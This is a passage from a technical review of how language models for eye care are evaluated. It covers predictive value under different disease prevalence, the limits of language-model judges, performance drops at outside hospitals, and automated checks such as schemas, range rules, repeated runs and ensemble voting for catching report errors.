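Researchers often choose cases so that diseased and healthy eyes are equally common. This lets them measure sensitivity without collecting thousands of healthy reports, but it makes the model's warnings look more reliable than they would be in a clinic. Suppose a model has 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In a test with 100 diseased and 100 healthy eyes, it flags 95 diseased eyes and 10 healthy ones, so 90% of its warnings are correct. Among 10,000 people of whom 2% have the disease, it flags 190 diseased and 980 healthy people, so only 16% of its warnings are correct.

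Measured sensitivity also depends on which diseased cases a test includes. Advanced glaucoma is easier to recognise than early glaucoma, so a test with mostly advanced cases overstates sensitivity for patients whose sight doctors could still protect. Arens and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing letters at random, although they left out incomplete ones. They noticed that their model did best on common, standardised cases such as macular degeneration and sometimes struggled with individual treatment plans. A random sample of 86 letters probably contains too few unusual cases to measure that difference.

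### Language models as judges

Because doctors' time limits the size of a review, researchers increasingly use a second language model to grade the output of the first. *Artificial Authority* describes a study by Croxford and colleagues in which such a judge took 22 seconds to grade a summary of patient records, compared with about ten minutes for a physician. A judge could therefore grade thousands of reports, which would make the confidence interval very narrow. But if the judge consistently misses an error, a larger sample only narrows the interval around an incorrect estimate.

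Arens and colleagues had two models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Gemma 2, grade summaries from the same letters as the physicians did. Both models also received the original human-written summary as a guide. Overall, 52% of the models' grades were in the top two categories, compared with 66% of the physicians', which the researchers describe as good alignment. The results on the separate measures differ from this overall result.

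| Share of grades in the top two categories | Physicians | GPT-3.5 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medically correct | 57% | 27% | 44% |
| Formally correct | 89% | 76% | 88% |
| Useful | 57% | 26% | 21% |
| Saves time | 60% | 62% | 75% |

GPT-3.5 gave only 23 of 85 summaries one of the top two grades for medical correctness. Its grades were close to the physicians' only on whether a summary would save time, which matters least for safety. The judges were stricter than the physicians on average, but neither gave any summary the lowest grade for medical correctness, which the physicians gave in 17% of their ratings. Both judges mostly used the middle of the scale, so they would have been little help in finding the worst summaries.

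Even if a language model judge and a doctor approved the same percentage of summaries, this wouldn't prove that the judge works. Each could approve half of the summaries, but a different half. Only comparing their verdicts on each summary would show whether they agree. Arens and colleagues chose not to calculate this agreement, on the grounds that language models are not human raters.

A small comparison can make an AI grader look better than it is, as an earlier eye study shows. In *Fine-tuning Large Language Model (LLM) Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Ophthalmology*, Tan, Elangovan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned five models on 368 questions and answers about eyes. GPT-4 then scored the models' 200 answers to 40 new questions. Its ranking of the five models had a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking by five clinicians, where 1 would be a perfect match.

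The 0.90 correlation comes from ranking five models, not from comparing 200 scores. GPT-4 and the clinicians agreed on the first, fourth and fifth places and swapped the second and third. Five of the 120 possible rankings would match the clinicians' at least this well, so a random ranking would do so about 4% of the time. On eight questions about glaucoma, which the training had not covered, the correlation fell to 0.70. GPT-4 caught some alarming errors, including an answer that described cataract surgery on a child still in the womb. But it missed a false statement that patients lie on their side for a laser treatment, when they actually sit up.

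The same group's 2026 study had similar limits. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, and its ranking of only four models had a correlation of 0.80 with the ophthalmologists' ranking. A random ranking would do at least as well one time in six. GPT-4 Turbo also gave every model a higher average score than any of the three ophthalmologists did, and its averages were at least one point out of five above the most senior doctor's. It gave the worst model 3.52 for safety, while the senior doctor gave it 2.11. A quarter of that model's answers contained fabricated information, such as calling the trabecular meshwork, the tissue that drains fluid from the eye, "treacle". A judge like this may help developers choose between models, but its scores can't show that the chosen model is safe.

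Newer LLM judges do well on some tasks. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that judges often had moderate to strong agreement with experts, though this varied a good deal between tasks. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge with explicit criteria agreed with physicians on 93.1% of answers to questions about surgery (kappa 0.85). For accuracy, the judge used by Bulla and colleagues agreed more closely with the senior ophthalmologist (0.79) than the trainee did (0.66). The judge had the ophthalmologist's own reference answers, which probably helped, but it also agreed closely with the trainee (0.75).

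Judges are much worse at noticing what is missing. In Bulla and colleagues' study, the judge had a kappa of only 0.44 with the senior ophthalmologist for completeness. Fox and colleagues, whose lead author works for the AI company Composo, tested this by making several hundred altered versions of about a hundred accurate clinical notes, each with a single change. Across eight types of judge, the altered note scored below the original 79% to 94% of the time when a fact was added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one was omitted. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers suggest this is because an omission leaves no text for the judge to check. Judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods still flagged only 37% of notes with an omission.

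DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, reached a similar conclusion in a study of answers to patients' medical questions. Their judges could barely tell complete answers from incomplete ones. To find 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers. When a judge and the clinicians both considered an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases, although counting matching verdicts would have scored all of these cases as successes.

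Judges also tend to prefer text written by language models. In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, models from three companies all favoured a GPT-4 system's replies to patients over clinicians' drafts. Li and colleagues list other known biases, such as favouring longer answers or the first answer shown. Researchers can reduce these biases by hiding the source, limiting length and presenting each pair in both orders.

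Pakull and colleagues' audit is especially relevant to Freiburg because it also used German clinical texts. They tested six models that a hospital can run on its own computers, and calculated what would have changed if the best-performing ones had replaced the experts as judges. The model judge gave a different grade from the experts in 57.2% of cases and picked a different winner in 41.7% of comparisons between two summaries. It scored accuracy too high and thoroughness too low. Experts preferred the human-written summary in 84.6% of comparisons, compared with 66.3% for the model judge.

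In a separate task, the judges looked for errors in letters to cancer patients. The most sensitive judge missed 10% of the errors that experts considered major or critical (confidence interval 5% to 18%), but also raised many false alarms. The least sensitive missed 87%. More detailed instructions helped some judges and made others worse, so a hospital can't assume that a judge that worked in one study will work with the hospital's own prompt and reports.

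*AI Consilium* (2026) recommends comparing a judge with physicians on each criterion separately. For eye reports, this would mean separate checks for wrong diagnoses, omissions and laterality errors. Doctors would still need to grade enough reports to validate the judge, because small samples limit this comparison too. If a judge catches all 20 serious errors in a validation set, it could still plausibly miss up to 15% of such errors, by the rule of three.

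### What eye studies usually measure

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined how researchers test language models for eye care. They searched four databases up to November 2024 and included 187 studies, most of which tested general models on written questions.

| Feature | Studies out of 187 |
|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 176 (94%) |
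| Compared the model with ophthalmologists | 63 (34%) |
| Used real patient data | 45 (24%) |
| Included images | 19 (10%) |
| Measured calibration or uncertainty | 5 (3%) |
| Tested the model in a real clinical setting | 4 (2%) |

In another 48 studies, the reviewers couldn't tell where the test data came from. The remaining 94 used invented patients or questions that did not involve a case. None of the four studies in clinical settings was a randomised trial, in which chance decides which patients or doctors get the model's help.

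Studies also measured "accuracy" differently. Some researchers counted correct answers, while others averaged ratings on scales whose points had different meanings. Zhang and colleagues therefore pooled only diagnostic results for which researchers had marked open-ended answers as right or wrong. Across these 28 evaluations from 17 studies, the pooled accuracy was 59.4%, with a confidence interval of 48.8% to 69.2%.

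That interval describes the average across very different tests, and the accuracy of one model in one clinic could fall far outside it. The reviewers estimated that 94.5% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. The older GPT-3.5 had a higher pooled accuracy than GPT-4 (64.9% compared with 55.9%), probably because one study tested GPT-4, but not GPT-3.5, on 422 unusually difficult cases. Zhang and colleagues did not assess the studies for risk of bias because they knew of no validated tool for such research, so the pooled figure is not adjusted for unblinded reviewers or poor reference standards.

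## Will a model trained at one hospital work at another?

A model usually performs worse at a hospital that supplied none of its training data, but the size of the drop is hard to predict. In studies of ophthalmic models, it ranges from almost nothing to nearly half the score. Many developers don't measure it. Ophtha-LLaMA2's training and test reports, for example, came from the same source.

### What changes between hospitals

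Some differences between hospitals mainly affect models that read images, while others affect text-only models just as much.

| What differs | Text-only model | Model that reads images |
|---|---|---|
| Device and software version | Affected only through printed numbers | Also affected by noise, contrast and resolution |
| Report template | Information appears in unfamiliar places | Drafts may not suit the local format |
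| Language and abbreviations | Unfamiliar or ambiguous words | Drafts may use the wrong terms |
| Patient population | Affected through the findings and history | Eyes also look different |
| Disease mix | Affected | Affected |
| Referral patterns | Affected | Affected |
| Local habits of diagnosis | Affected | Affected |

A new scanner can cause errors in a text-only model even though the model never receives the scan. OCT devices from different makers measure retinal thickness between different layers, so a normal value on one device can suggest swelling on another. A software update can have the same effect if it changes how the device finds the layers.

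Templates and abbreviations cause more obvious trouble for text-only models. "MD" means mean deviation in a visual field report but may mean macular degeneration in a letter. A model trained on reports that always list the right eye first may swap the two eyes' findings at a hospital that lists the left eye first.

Differences between patients matter most when a model interprets images. Severe short-sightedness, for example, stretches the eye and changes the appearance of the optic nerve head. A model trained where few people are severely short-sighted may mistake these changes for glaucoma.

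Referral patterns determine which patients reach the clinic. Holland and colleagues cite an audit at the Southampton Eye Unit that found no treatable form of macular degeneration in 74.2% of referrals. A hospital that receives its patients from other eye specialists would see fewer healthy people and more complicated cases.

Diagnostic habits are harder to spot because the model learns them as the correct answer. Holland and colleagues trained RetinaVLM on British definitions of macular degeneration, and some of its errors reflected differences between British and Austrian ophthalmologists' definitions. Their doctors also disagreed about patients with fluid that probably came from something pulling on the retina. The junior ophthalmologists did not refer these patients for urgent treatment, but the senior ones wanted to rule out abnormal vessels first. A model that had learned either rule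 would seem to make mistakes at a hospital that followed the other.

### How prevalence changes the meaning of a result

A model's warnings look more reliable in a test with many diseased eyes than in ordinary use. The same difference can arise between two hospitals if disease is more common at one of them. The table shows what happens among 1,000 patients when a model has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity at both hospitals.

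| | Retina clinic (20% have the disease) | Screening programme (2% have it) |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients | 200 | 20 |
| Diseased patients flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Healthy people | 800 | 980 |
| Healthy people flagged | 40 | 49 |
| Positive results that are right | 180 of 220 (82%) | 18 of 67 (27%) |

The last row is the positive predictive value:

sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

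To keep this value at 82% in the screening programme, the model could flag only 4 of the 980 healthy people, which would require a specificity of 99.6%. Negative results, by contrast, are more reliable in the screening programme, where 0.2% of the people the model clears have the disease, compared with 2.6% in the retina clinic.

Duan, Qi and Tu (2025), in *Knowledge-enhanced AI drives diagnosis of multiple retinal diseases in fundus fluorescein angiography*, tested an image classifier at its home hospital and at another one. Its sensitivity for wet macular degeneration was almost the same at both (71.3% and 70.8%), and so was its specificity (94.9% and 94.5%). But the share of its positive results that were right fell from 79% to 66%, mainly because the disease made up 21% of the images at the first hospital and only 13% at the second. Even if sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same,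 the share would have fallen to about 68%.

### Random splits, later patients and other hospitals

A random split is the easiest test because the training and test cases come from the same devices, doctors and months. The test is even easier if one of a patient's eyes is in the training set and the other is in the test set. *From Retinal Pixels to Patients* (2025), a review of AI for diabetic retinopathy, warns that this inflates accuracy.

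Testing on patients from a later period is harder. In two years a clinic may buy a scanner, update its software, hire new doctors or change its report template, but most of the staff, the local habits and the kinds of patients stay the same. At a different hospital, all of these can differ. The review cites a classifier that was almost perfect on one public collection of retinal photographs but only about 80% accurate on another.

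This order isn't strict. A neighbouring hospital with the same scanners, and doctors who trained together, may be an easier test than the home hospital after a change of device. It therefore helps to know how the test setting differed from the training setting. Holland and colleagues describe their 95 referred patients as an external test set. These patients were a new group, but they attended the same Southampton unit that supplied the training data, and the scanners were from the same manufacturer.

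Duan and colleagues used both harder tests. They trained their classifier on images from 2017 to 2022, then tested it on images from January 2023 to January 2025 at the same hospital and at another one. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.92 in both tests. The AUC measures how well a model's scores separate cases with and without a disease, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. By this measure, the classifier performed as well overall at the other hospital. However, the outside test included only 23 healthy images, too few to estimate the false alarm rate in healthy people with any precision.

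### Eye models tested at outside hospitals

OBUSight is the clearest example of external validation for a model that writes eye reports. Liu and colleagues trained it on ultrasound in Hangzhou and tested it in Guangzhou, at a hospital with different devices and a different report style. At both hospitals, they tested it separately on patients who had several conditions.

| Measure | Hangzhou | Guangzhou | Hangzhou, several conditions | Guangzhou, several conditions |
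|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (shared wording) | 0.859 | 0.406 | 0.754 | 0.306 |
| Sensitivity for findings | 85.0% | 79.8% | 72.7% | 66.2% |
| Specificity for findings | 96.9% | 91.2% | 92.4% | 87.7% |
| AUC for findings | 0.907 | 0.855 | 0.826 | 0.769 |

The ROUGE-L score, which measures shared wording, fell by more than half, largely because the Guangzhou reports were about a third shorter and worded differently. The model's ability to identify findings declined much less, so relying on ROUGE-L alone would greatly overestimate the drop in clinical performance.

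The drop in performance still matters clinically, because the model wrongly reported 8.8% of absent findings as present in Guangzhou, nearly three times the 3.1% in Hangzhou. But sensitivity fell more when patients had several conditions than when the model was moved to another hospital. A hospital that treats many such patients could therefore see a large drop in sensitivity even with the same scanners and report template.

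The Guangzhou test sets also contained no normal eyes, so they can't show whether the model mistakes normal eyes for staphyloma more often there than in Hangzhou. Liu and colleagues excluded poor images and incomplete reports at both hospitals.

VOLMO's F1 for diabetic retinopathy fell from 0.92 to 0.50 on the UK Biobank photographs. But Qin and colleagues found that other models also did badly on them. RETFound, a retinal image model they had fine-tuned for this task, fell from 0.85 to 0.53, and MedGemma-4B fell from 0.94 to 0.37. This suggests that the photographs or their labels were unusually difficult, and that VOLMO's training was not the only problem. The UK Biobank estimates are also imprecise, with a standard deviation of about 0.09 for VOLMO.

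Training on data from many hospitals may reduce the drop in performance. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice*, trained ReVision on 485,980 retinal photographs and their reports from 162 hospitals in a Chinese telemedicine programme. ReVision classifies images and doesn't write reports. Without further training, it had an AUC of 0.938 across 30 disease categories at ten other hospitals in the programme. Two earlier retinal models scored 0.774 and 0.826 on the same photographs. ReVision's AUC was 0.977 for outpatients in Shanghai and 0.944 for a screening group in Handan.

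A weakness of the ten-hospital test is that senior ophthalmologists at one Beijing centre wrote the reports that supplied both the training text and the test labels. The local hospitals took the photographs, so the test covered new cameras and patients, but it did not compare the model with diagnoses made by doctors elsewhere. The Shanghai result is better evidence of transfer, because its labels did not come from the programme's reports and OCT scans confirmed the diagnoses.

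A hospital also needs a working cut-off, which a high AUC doesn't provide. At the ten hospitals, ReVision's sensitivity was 76.1% at 95% specificity, but Guo and colleagues could find the cut-off for this only because they already had the labels. They recommend that each hospital set its own cut-off using local cases. Even 95% specificity may be too low for a model that checks for 30 diseases at once, since a 5% false alarm rate for each disease would average about 1.5 false alarms per healthy eye.

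*A systematic review of vision and vision-language foundation models in ophthalmology* notes that several other retinal models maintained high performance on external datasets. Most of these results are for image classification, so they are weaker evidence about drafted reports.

### Models that read only text

Text-only models can fail just as badly. In *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026) trained four small medical language models to find problems, tests and treatments in clinical notes. They used public American notes and 200 notes from a cancer hospital network in Pakistan, labelled by local doctors. The table shows F1 scores.

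| Training notes | Test notes | GatorTron | BioMegatron | ClinicalBERT | BioBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | American | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| American | Pakistani | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Pakistani | Pakistani | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Pakistani | American | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

Every model trained on one country's notes did much worse on the other's. Different experts labelled the two collections and may have disagreed about where a term begins and ends, which may explain part of the drop. GPT-3.5, a general model that the researchers did not fine-tune, scored higher on the Pakistani notes than on the American ones (0.91 against 0.77), so the drop was not simply due to the Pakistani notes being harder.

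The evidence for larger fine-tuned models is limited. Rajaganapathy, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Synoptic reporting by summarizing cancer pathology reports using large language models*, fine-tuned LLaMA-2 to fill in 22 fields from pathology reports at the Mayo Clinic. Their outside test used only 40 notes on two types of cancer and covered only four of the 22 fields. The fine-tuned model did better than GPT-4o on tumour type and side of the body, but worse on tumour site and procedure.

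Rajaganapathy and colleagues' model performed about as well as GPT-4o on documents from another hospital, and they conclude from this that their technique is generalisable. The comparison doesn't show how much accuracy their model lost on those documents. The documents were also progress notes rather than pathology reports, so the test changed the type of document as well as the hospital. The researchers acknowledge that their model mostly reflects the Mayo Clinic's writing styles and template.

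In a larger study, *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuned models could recognise when a note contained too little evidence for a firm diagnosis. They trained four models on notes from a public American collection and tested them on 908 notes from Minnesota. The models still did better than the versions without fine-tuning, but their accuracy at recognising uncertain cases fell from 59–66% to an average of 50% on the Minnesota notes.

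A study can use notes from two hospitals without externally validating a model. In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) asked 46 general models to identify 29 conditions in 380 notes from two American institutions. They did not fine-tune any of the models and combined the two institutions' notes for the main results, so the study can't show how well a model fine-tuned at one hospital works at another.

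The disease mix can differ widely between institutions. In the notes Mukherjee and colleagues studied, anaemia from blood loss appeared in 0.6% of those from one institution and 26.5% of those from the other. The first set consisted of admission notes and the second of discharge notes, which probably explains part of the difference. They also point out that some models may have been trained on the second set, which is public. It can be hard to know whether a general model has already seen published test notes.

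### Rewriting reports in standard terms

If differences in wording cause errors, another model could first translate every report into the same vocabulary. In *RetSTA*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed such a model for reports on the back of the eye. They compiled 362 standard terms from international guidelines and 451,956 clinical reports, then paired original reports with standardised versions.

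The researchers trained a first model on 2,000 of these pairs, which they expanded to 10,000 by adding typing errors, synonyms, negations and expressions of doubt. This model rewrote 60,000 more reports. After removing obvious contradictions and near-duplicates, they used its output, along with English translations, to train the final model. On Chinese reports, the final model scored 94.3 on ROUGE-L, compared with 84.4 for the best general model.

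Standard terms can help a second model that has trained only on that vocabulary, but rewriting reports into those terms can introduce errors. If a doctor writes "?early CNV LE", meaning possible early abnormal vessels in the left eye, and the rewriting model drops the question mark, the next model receives a firm diagnosis with no sign of the doctor's doubt. The rewriting model may also omit a finding outside the 362 terms or replace it with the nearest available term. The result will look tidy despite these errors, so a clinician may be less likely to suspect them.

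RetSTA's training method could also pass on mistakes. If the first model consistently misread an abbreviation, the final model would learn the misreading as correct. Cai and colleagues measured only shared wording. They did not count clinical errors or report a test at a named outside hospital, so it is unclear how often the rewriting changes a report's meaning.

Rewriting also doesn't remove differences in scanners, patients or diagnostic habits. *When Validation Fails* (2025) gives an example from outside language models. Its model predicted blood pressure from hospital records using only inputs defined the same way in both datasets, but its R² still fell from 0.214 to −0.115 on the outside data. A negative R² means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average.

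### A local test

A hospital can measure the drop in performance by testing the finished model on its own cases before anyone relies on the output. It should use consecutive cases, including unreadable scans, rare diseases and patients with several conditions. Testing only clear examples would hide many of the problems that appear at a new site.

The hospital also needs its own reference standard. Two local specialists could diagnose each case independently, without seeing the model's answer, and a third could settle disagreements. A specialist from elsewhere could also read a sample. Without this check, the hospital might mistake a difference in local convention for an error, or fail to notice that its own doctors share a bad habit.

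A hospital testing a model should report results separately by device, disease and patient group, because overall accuracy can hide poor performance in one of them. For example, a model that is right on 95% of 800 scans from an old device and 70% of 200 scans from a new one has an overall accuracy of 90%. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) suggests also grouping outside patients by how closely they resemble the training patients. In its tests, errors increased as patients became less similar. A poor overall result may therefore mean that the model works for patients like those it was trained on but not for others.

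The hospital should decide what result it will accept before it sees any. After a disappointing test, it is tempting to conclude that a lower figure was good enough all along. An invented set of rules for a model that flags urgent retinal disease might look like this:

| Measure | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Urgent cases flagged | At least 95%, with a confidence interval that starts no lower than 90% |
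| Healthy patients flagged | No more than 5% |
| Positive results that are right | At least 75% |
| Sensitivity for each device and patient group | No more than 5 points below the overall figure |
| Wrong-eye errors | No more than the rate in the hospital's own reports |

Flagging 133 of 140 urgent cases would just meet the first requirement. If 20% of patients have urgent disease, the hospital would need about 700 consecutive patients to find 140 urgent cases, but at 2% it would need about 7,000. It could add past urgent cases to measure sensitivity, as long as it calculates the predictive value from the consecutive patients only. If a patient group has too few cases to judge, the hospital can collect more or not use the model for that group for now.

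Cases used to choose the cut-off or adjust the prompt must stay out of the final test. The hospital should also record the versions of the model and the scanner software, since a later change to either could make the test result outdated.

### Retraining at each hospital

Retraining on local cases often works. In Hasheminasab and colleagues' study, training GatorTron on Pakistani notes raised its F1 on such notes from 0.58 to 0.78. Their dataset table lists only 120 training notes, few enough for a hospital with willing experts to label. For RetSTA, 400 pairs of reports, expanded to 2,000 with artificial variations, worked almost as well as 2,000 original pairs (ROUGE-L 87.8 against 88.2).

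But retraining may not beat a general model. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information* describes a model fine-tuned on 500 Japanese clinical notes. The model's F1 was 0.906, compared with 0.875 for a general model given a few examples in its prompt, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Retraining also teaches the model the local doctors' mistakes, and testing it against those doctors' diagnoses won't reveal them. A hospital that retrains a model therefore needs an outside review of its reference standard even more.

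Retraining a model at each hospital leaves less evidence about how well each version works. If 20 hospitals test the same model on 140 urgent cases each, they can pool 2,800 cases. With a sensitivity of 95%, the pooled confidence interval would run from about 94% to 96%, and the hospitals could also learn about errors too rare to appear at any one of them. If each hospital retrains the model, there are 20 different models with 140 cases each, and each interval runs from about 90% to 98%. A good result at one hospital is then much weaker evidence about the model at the next.

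It therefore makes sense for a hospital to test the shared model first and, if it falls short, try a local cut-off or a few local examples in the prompt. Retraining is worth considering if these don't help, but the hospital then needs to test the new model on cases not used in its training.

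## Can automatic checks and confidence scores catch errors?

Simple rules can catch an empty field or an impossible eye pressure, but not a plausible number recorded for the wrong eye. Confidence scores can help pick out doubtful reports for a person to read. However, most models' scores are too high, and a score that works at one hospital may not work at another.

### Fixed fields and the Oregon study

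The first safeguard is to fix the output's format in advance with a schema, which lists the fields the output must contain and the type of value each one takes, such as a number for retinal thickness. Some online services can force a model to follow a schema, so other software can read the result directly.

Zaidi and colleagues tested this at Oregon Health & Science University with the two GPT-4o pipelines mentioned earlier. Both received the text embedded in the files of 20 reports, five of each of four types. One pipeline used a schema and a very short prompt. The other used a detailed prompt without a schema, and a separate program converted the answer into fields. Each of the five runs covered 684 values.

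| Report type | Values right, schema | Values right, prompt only | Format right, schema | Format right, prompt only | Values right, first manual transcription |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual field | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.32% |
| Glaucoma overview | 97.45% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.13% |
| Nerve fibre layer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90.14% | 95.17% |
| Thickness map | 98.00% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

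The schema pipeline always produced a valid format, but it swapped the left and right eyes in some thickness maps and got some numbers wrong in the glaucoma overviews. The prompt-only pipeline's only fault was a missing space after some headings. A valid format doesn't guarantee correct content, because a schema can require a number for the right eye but can't check which eye the number came from.

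The schema pipeline also had the shorter prompt, so the study doesn't show that detailed prompts are safer than schemas. A pipeline with both a schema and a detailed prompt might do better than one with either alone. The sample was also small. By the rule of three, 20 reports without an error are compatible with errors in up to 15% of reports. The 684 values add less evidence than they seem to, because one unfamiliar layout could cause errors in many of them at once. All the reports came from one institution, and Zaidi and colleagues left out scanned pages.

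The first manual transcription was less accurate than the prompt-only pipeline on three of the four report types. Two reviewers corrected it before it became the reference standard. Such mistakes are not unusual. In a radiation oncology study, *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, manual review found mistakes in about 7.5% of the routine data used as the reference.

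### Missing values, ranges and sums

For extraction, Wang and colleagues recommend handling missing values explicitly and checking automatically for implausible ranges, wrong units, wrong eyes and contradictory fields. Many of these checks don't need a language model. *Creation of an Accurate Algorithm to Detect Snellen Best Documented Visual Acuity* describes an older rule-based program that searched 295,218 eye-clinic notes for the patient's best visual acuity and was right in 99% of the 100 notes that people checked. Developers can also combine rules with a language model. *OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)* describes a tool that uses fixed rules to find values such as eye pressure, visual acuity and the affected eye, and GPT-4 to interpret the chart.

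A model must be allowed to leave a field empty, or it may guess. In the Oregon study, the model returned "null" when a report lacked a value. Fixed lists of diagnoses need a similar option. The program in *Automated phenotyping of ophthalmologic diseases from routine medical records* matched eye diagnoses to a standard catalogue. When the catalogue lacked a term, such as Salzmann's nodular degeneration (a disease of the cornea), the program assigned the nearest term it could find, which produced a valid code for the wrong condition or a less specific one. A "not listed" option would have left such cases for a person.

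Range rules catch impossible values, such as an eye pressure of 170 mmHg, but not a pressure of 12 mistakenly changed to 21. Narrower limits catch more mistakes, but they also flag correct values from patients with severe disease. Unit rules catch values given in the wrong unit. For example, a retinal thickness of 0.25 millimetres equals 250 micrometres, but software that expects micrometres would interpret 0.25 as a retina with almost no thickness.

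Arithmetic is a stronger check when a report prints both the parts and their total or average. In one example from Zaidi and colleagues, the nerve fibre layer of the right eye measures 105, 57, 57 and 109 micrometres in its four quadrants. The average is 82, which matches the printed value. If a model misread 109 as 169, the average would be 97, and the mismatch would reveal the error. The left eye's quadrants (103, 80, 42 and 119) also match their printed average of 86. But this check would miss a complete swap of the two eyes, because both averages would still match.

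### Matching each value to its source

To catch a complete swap of right-eye and left-eye values, a program has to find each value and its eye label in the original report and compare them with the model's output. This is easy when the file contains readable text in a fixed layout, but a software update that moves the columns can break the check.

Comparing a report with the doctor's order, as Weng and colleagues did for X-rays, is less thorough. It can't catch a report that puts a left rib fracture on the right, because a chest X-ray shows both sides. Eye tests often have the same problem, since a report on scans of both eyes matches the order even if the left and right findings are swapped.

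Developers can also make the model link each statement to its source, but a statement about the patient has to link to that patient's own data. The training data for *RetiJev* (2026), a model for ophthalmic decisions, link to passages in published articles. Such a passage can support the claim that fluid under the retina often requires treatment, but not the claim that a particular patient has fluid. *Retinal OCTA Phenotyping with LLM Reporting for Alzheimer's Disease* (2026) describes separate checks for the two kinds of claim. A language model judged whether each report gave the patient's six blood vessel measurements correctly, and fixed rules compared the report's citations with an approved list.

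When a model drafts a report from an image, there is no source text to check it against. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tests each phrase against the image. The program finds the part of the image that a phrase seems to describe, disrupts it and asks the model for a new report. If the phrase stays the same, the model may not have based it on the image. The program combines this result with other signs to estimate the risk of fabrication. On a collection of chest X-rays, it ranked fabricated phrases better than earlier methods (90.2% against 85.1% on a measure where 100% is perfect). It does not check for omissions.

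### Agreement between findings and impression

A program can also check whether the diagnosis follows from the findings. For example, it could flag a report that describes a dry retina and then diagnoses active wet macular degeneration in the same eye.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DECIS*, built a more elaborate check for strabismus, in which the eyes are misaligned. An image classifier ranks the possible types from photographs of the patient looking in nine directions. A vision-language model then compares the visible signs with those that clinical rules require for the top-ranked diagnosis. If they don't match, the system tries the next one. The full system was right for 92.5% of patients, compared with 75.7% without the rules, the visual evidence or the check.

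Giving the model the rules and visual evidence without the checking step made the reports much more convincing but no more accurate. Specialists' average rating for consistency with clinical knowledge rose from 1.04 to 3.90 out of 5, while the diagnoses stayed the same. The test set had only about 107 patients, all from one centre, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Even a perfect check that a report's impression matches its findings would miss errors that are consistent with each other. If a model reports fluid that isn't there and then diagnoses wet macular degeneration, the check would not flag the diagnosis because it matches the false finding.

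### Repeated runs

Running a model several times exposes errors that vary from run to run. If a model swaps the left and right eyes at random in 2% of runs, two runs will both contain the swap only 0.04% of the time. Repeated runs won't expose an error the model makes every time, such as misreading a certain layout, because they will agree on the wrong answer. For about a fifth of the letters in the Portuguese triage study, ChatGPT-4o chose the same wrong category three times.

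The Oregon results don't show whether repeated runs would have exposed the swap. The thickness maps had an average accuracy of 98.00% with a standard deviation of 4.47 points, which is what four scores of 100% and one of 90% would produce. Zaidi and colleagues don't state whether each score is for a run or a report. Repetition would have exposed the swap if only one run went wrong, but not if the same report went wrong in every run.

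Zou and colleagues note that fabricated phrases can also stay the same when a model answers repeatedly. *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research*, a study of breast tissue images, cites earlier work in which agreement between repeated answers distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones only moderately well (AUC 0.68 to 0.79).

### Combining different models

Different models may make different mistakes, so comparing them can reveal errors that one model makes repeatedly. Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, tested six models on 856 chest X-rays with three kinds of question. They combined the models' answers and included a finding only if enough models reported it. In the table, the fabrication rate is the share of absent findings that the combined answer includes, and the omission rate is the share of real findings that it leaves out.

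| Rule for including a finding | Fabrication rate | Omission rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of six models reports it | 32.9% | 12.4% |
| At least two | 14.9% | 30.0% |
| At least three | 5.4% | 53.0% |
| At least four | 0.8% | 72.7% |
| Votes weighted by each model's record on that finding | 5.0% | 51.9% |

The last rule cut fabrications by 84.8% compared with the first, but it left out more than half of the real findings. A hospital that now uses one model would probably see a smaller reduction, because the first rule accepts anything that any of the six models reports. Wang and Li present the combined system as a filter before human review, not a replacement for it.

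The size of the trade-off may differ for eye reports. Wang and Li's main check searched for 12 chest findings by name, so it would not have caught a finding reported on the wrong side. The X-rays came from one institution, and some of the models were small and have since been surpassed by newer systems. Voting could be especially risky for rare eye diseases. The models missed many of the rarer chest findings, including 71.2% of collapsed lungs, and a majority vote would also remove a retinal detachment that only one model reported. Voting may work better for copying numbers from a printout, since each number has only one right value and the report can go to a person when the models disagree.

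Wang and Li also found that long answers were more likely to contain errors. Flagging answers longer than about 745 characters caught 68.7% of those with errors, but also flagged 10.7% of those without. Length did not help with yes-or-no questions, and it would probably be of little use for eye reports that follow a fixed template.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the reports to which it gives 80% confidence should be correct. Researchers usually sort these reports into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the size of each group.

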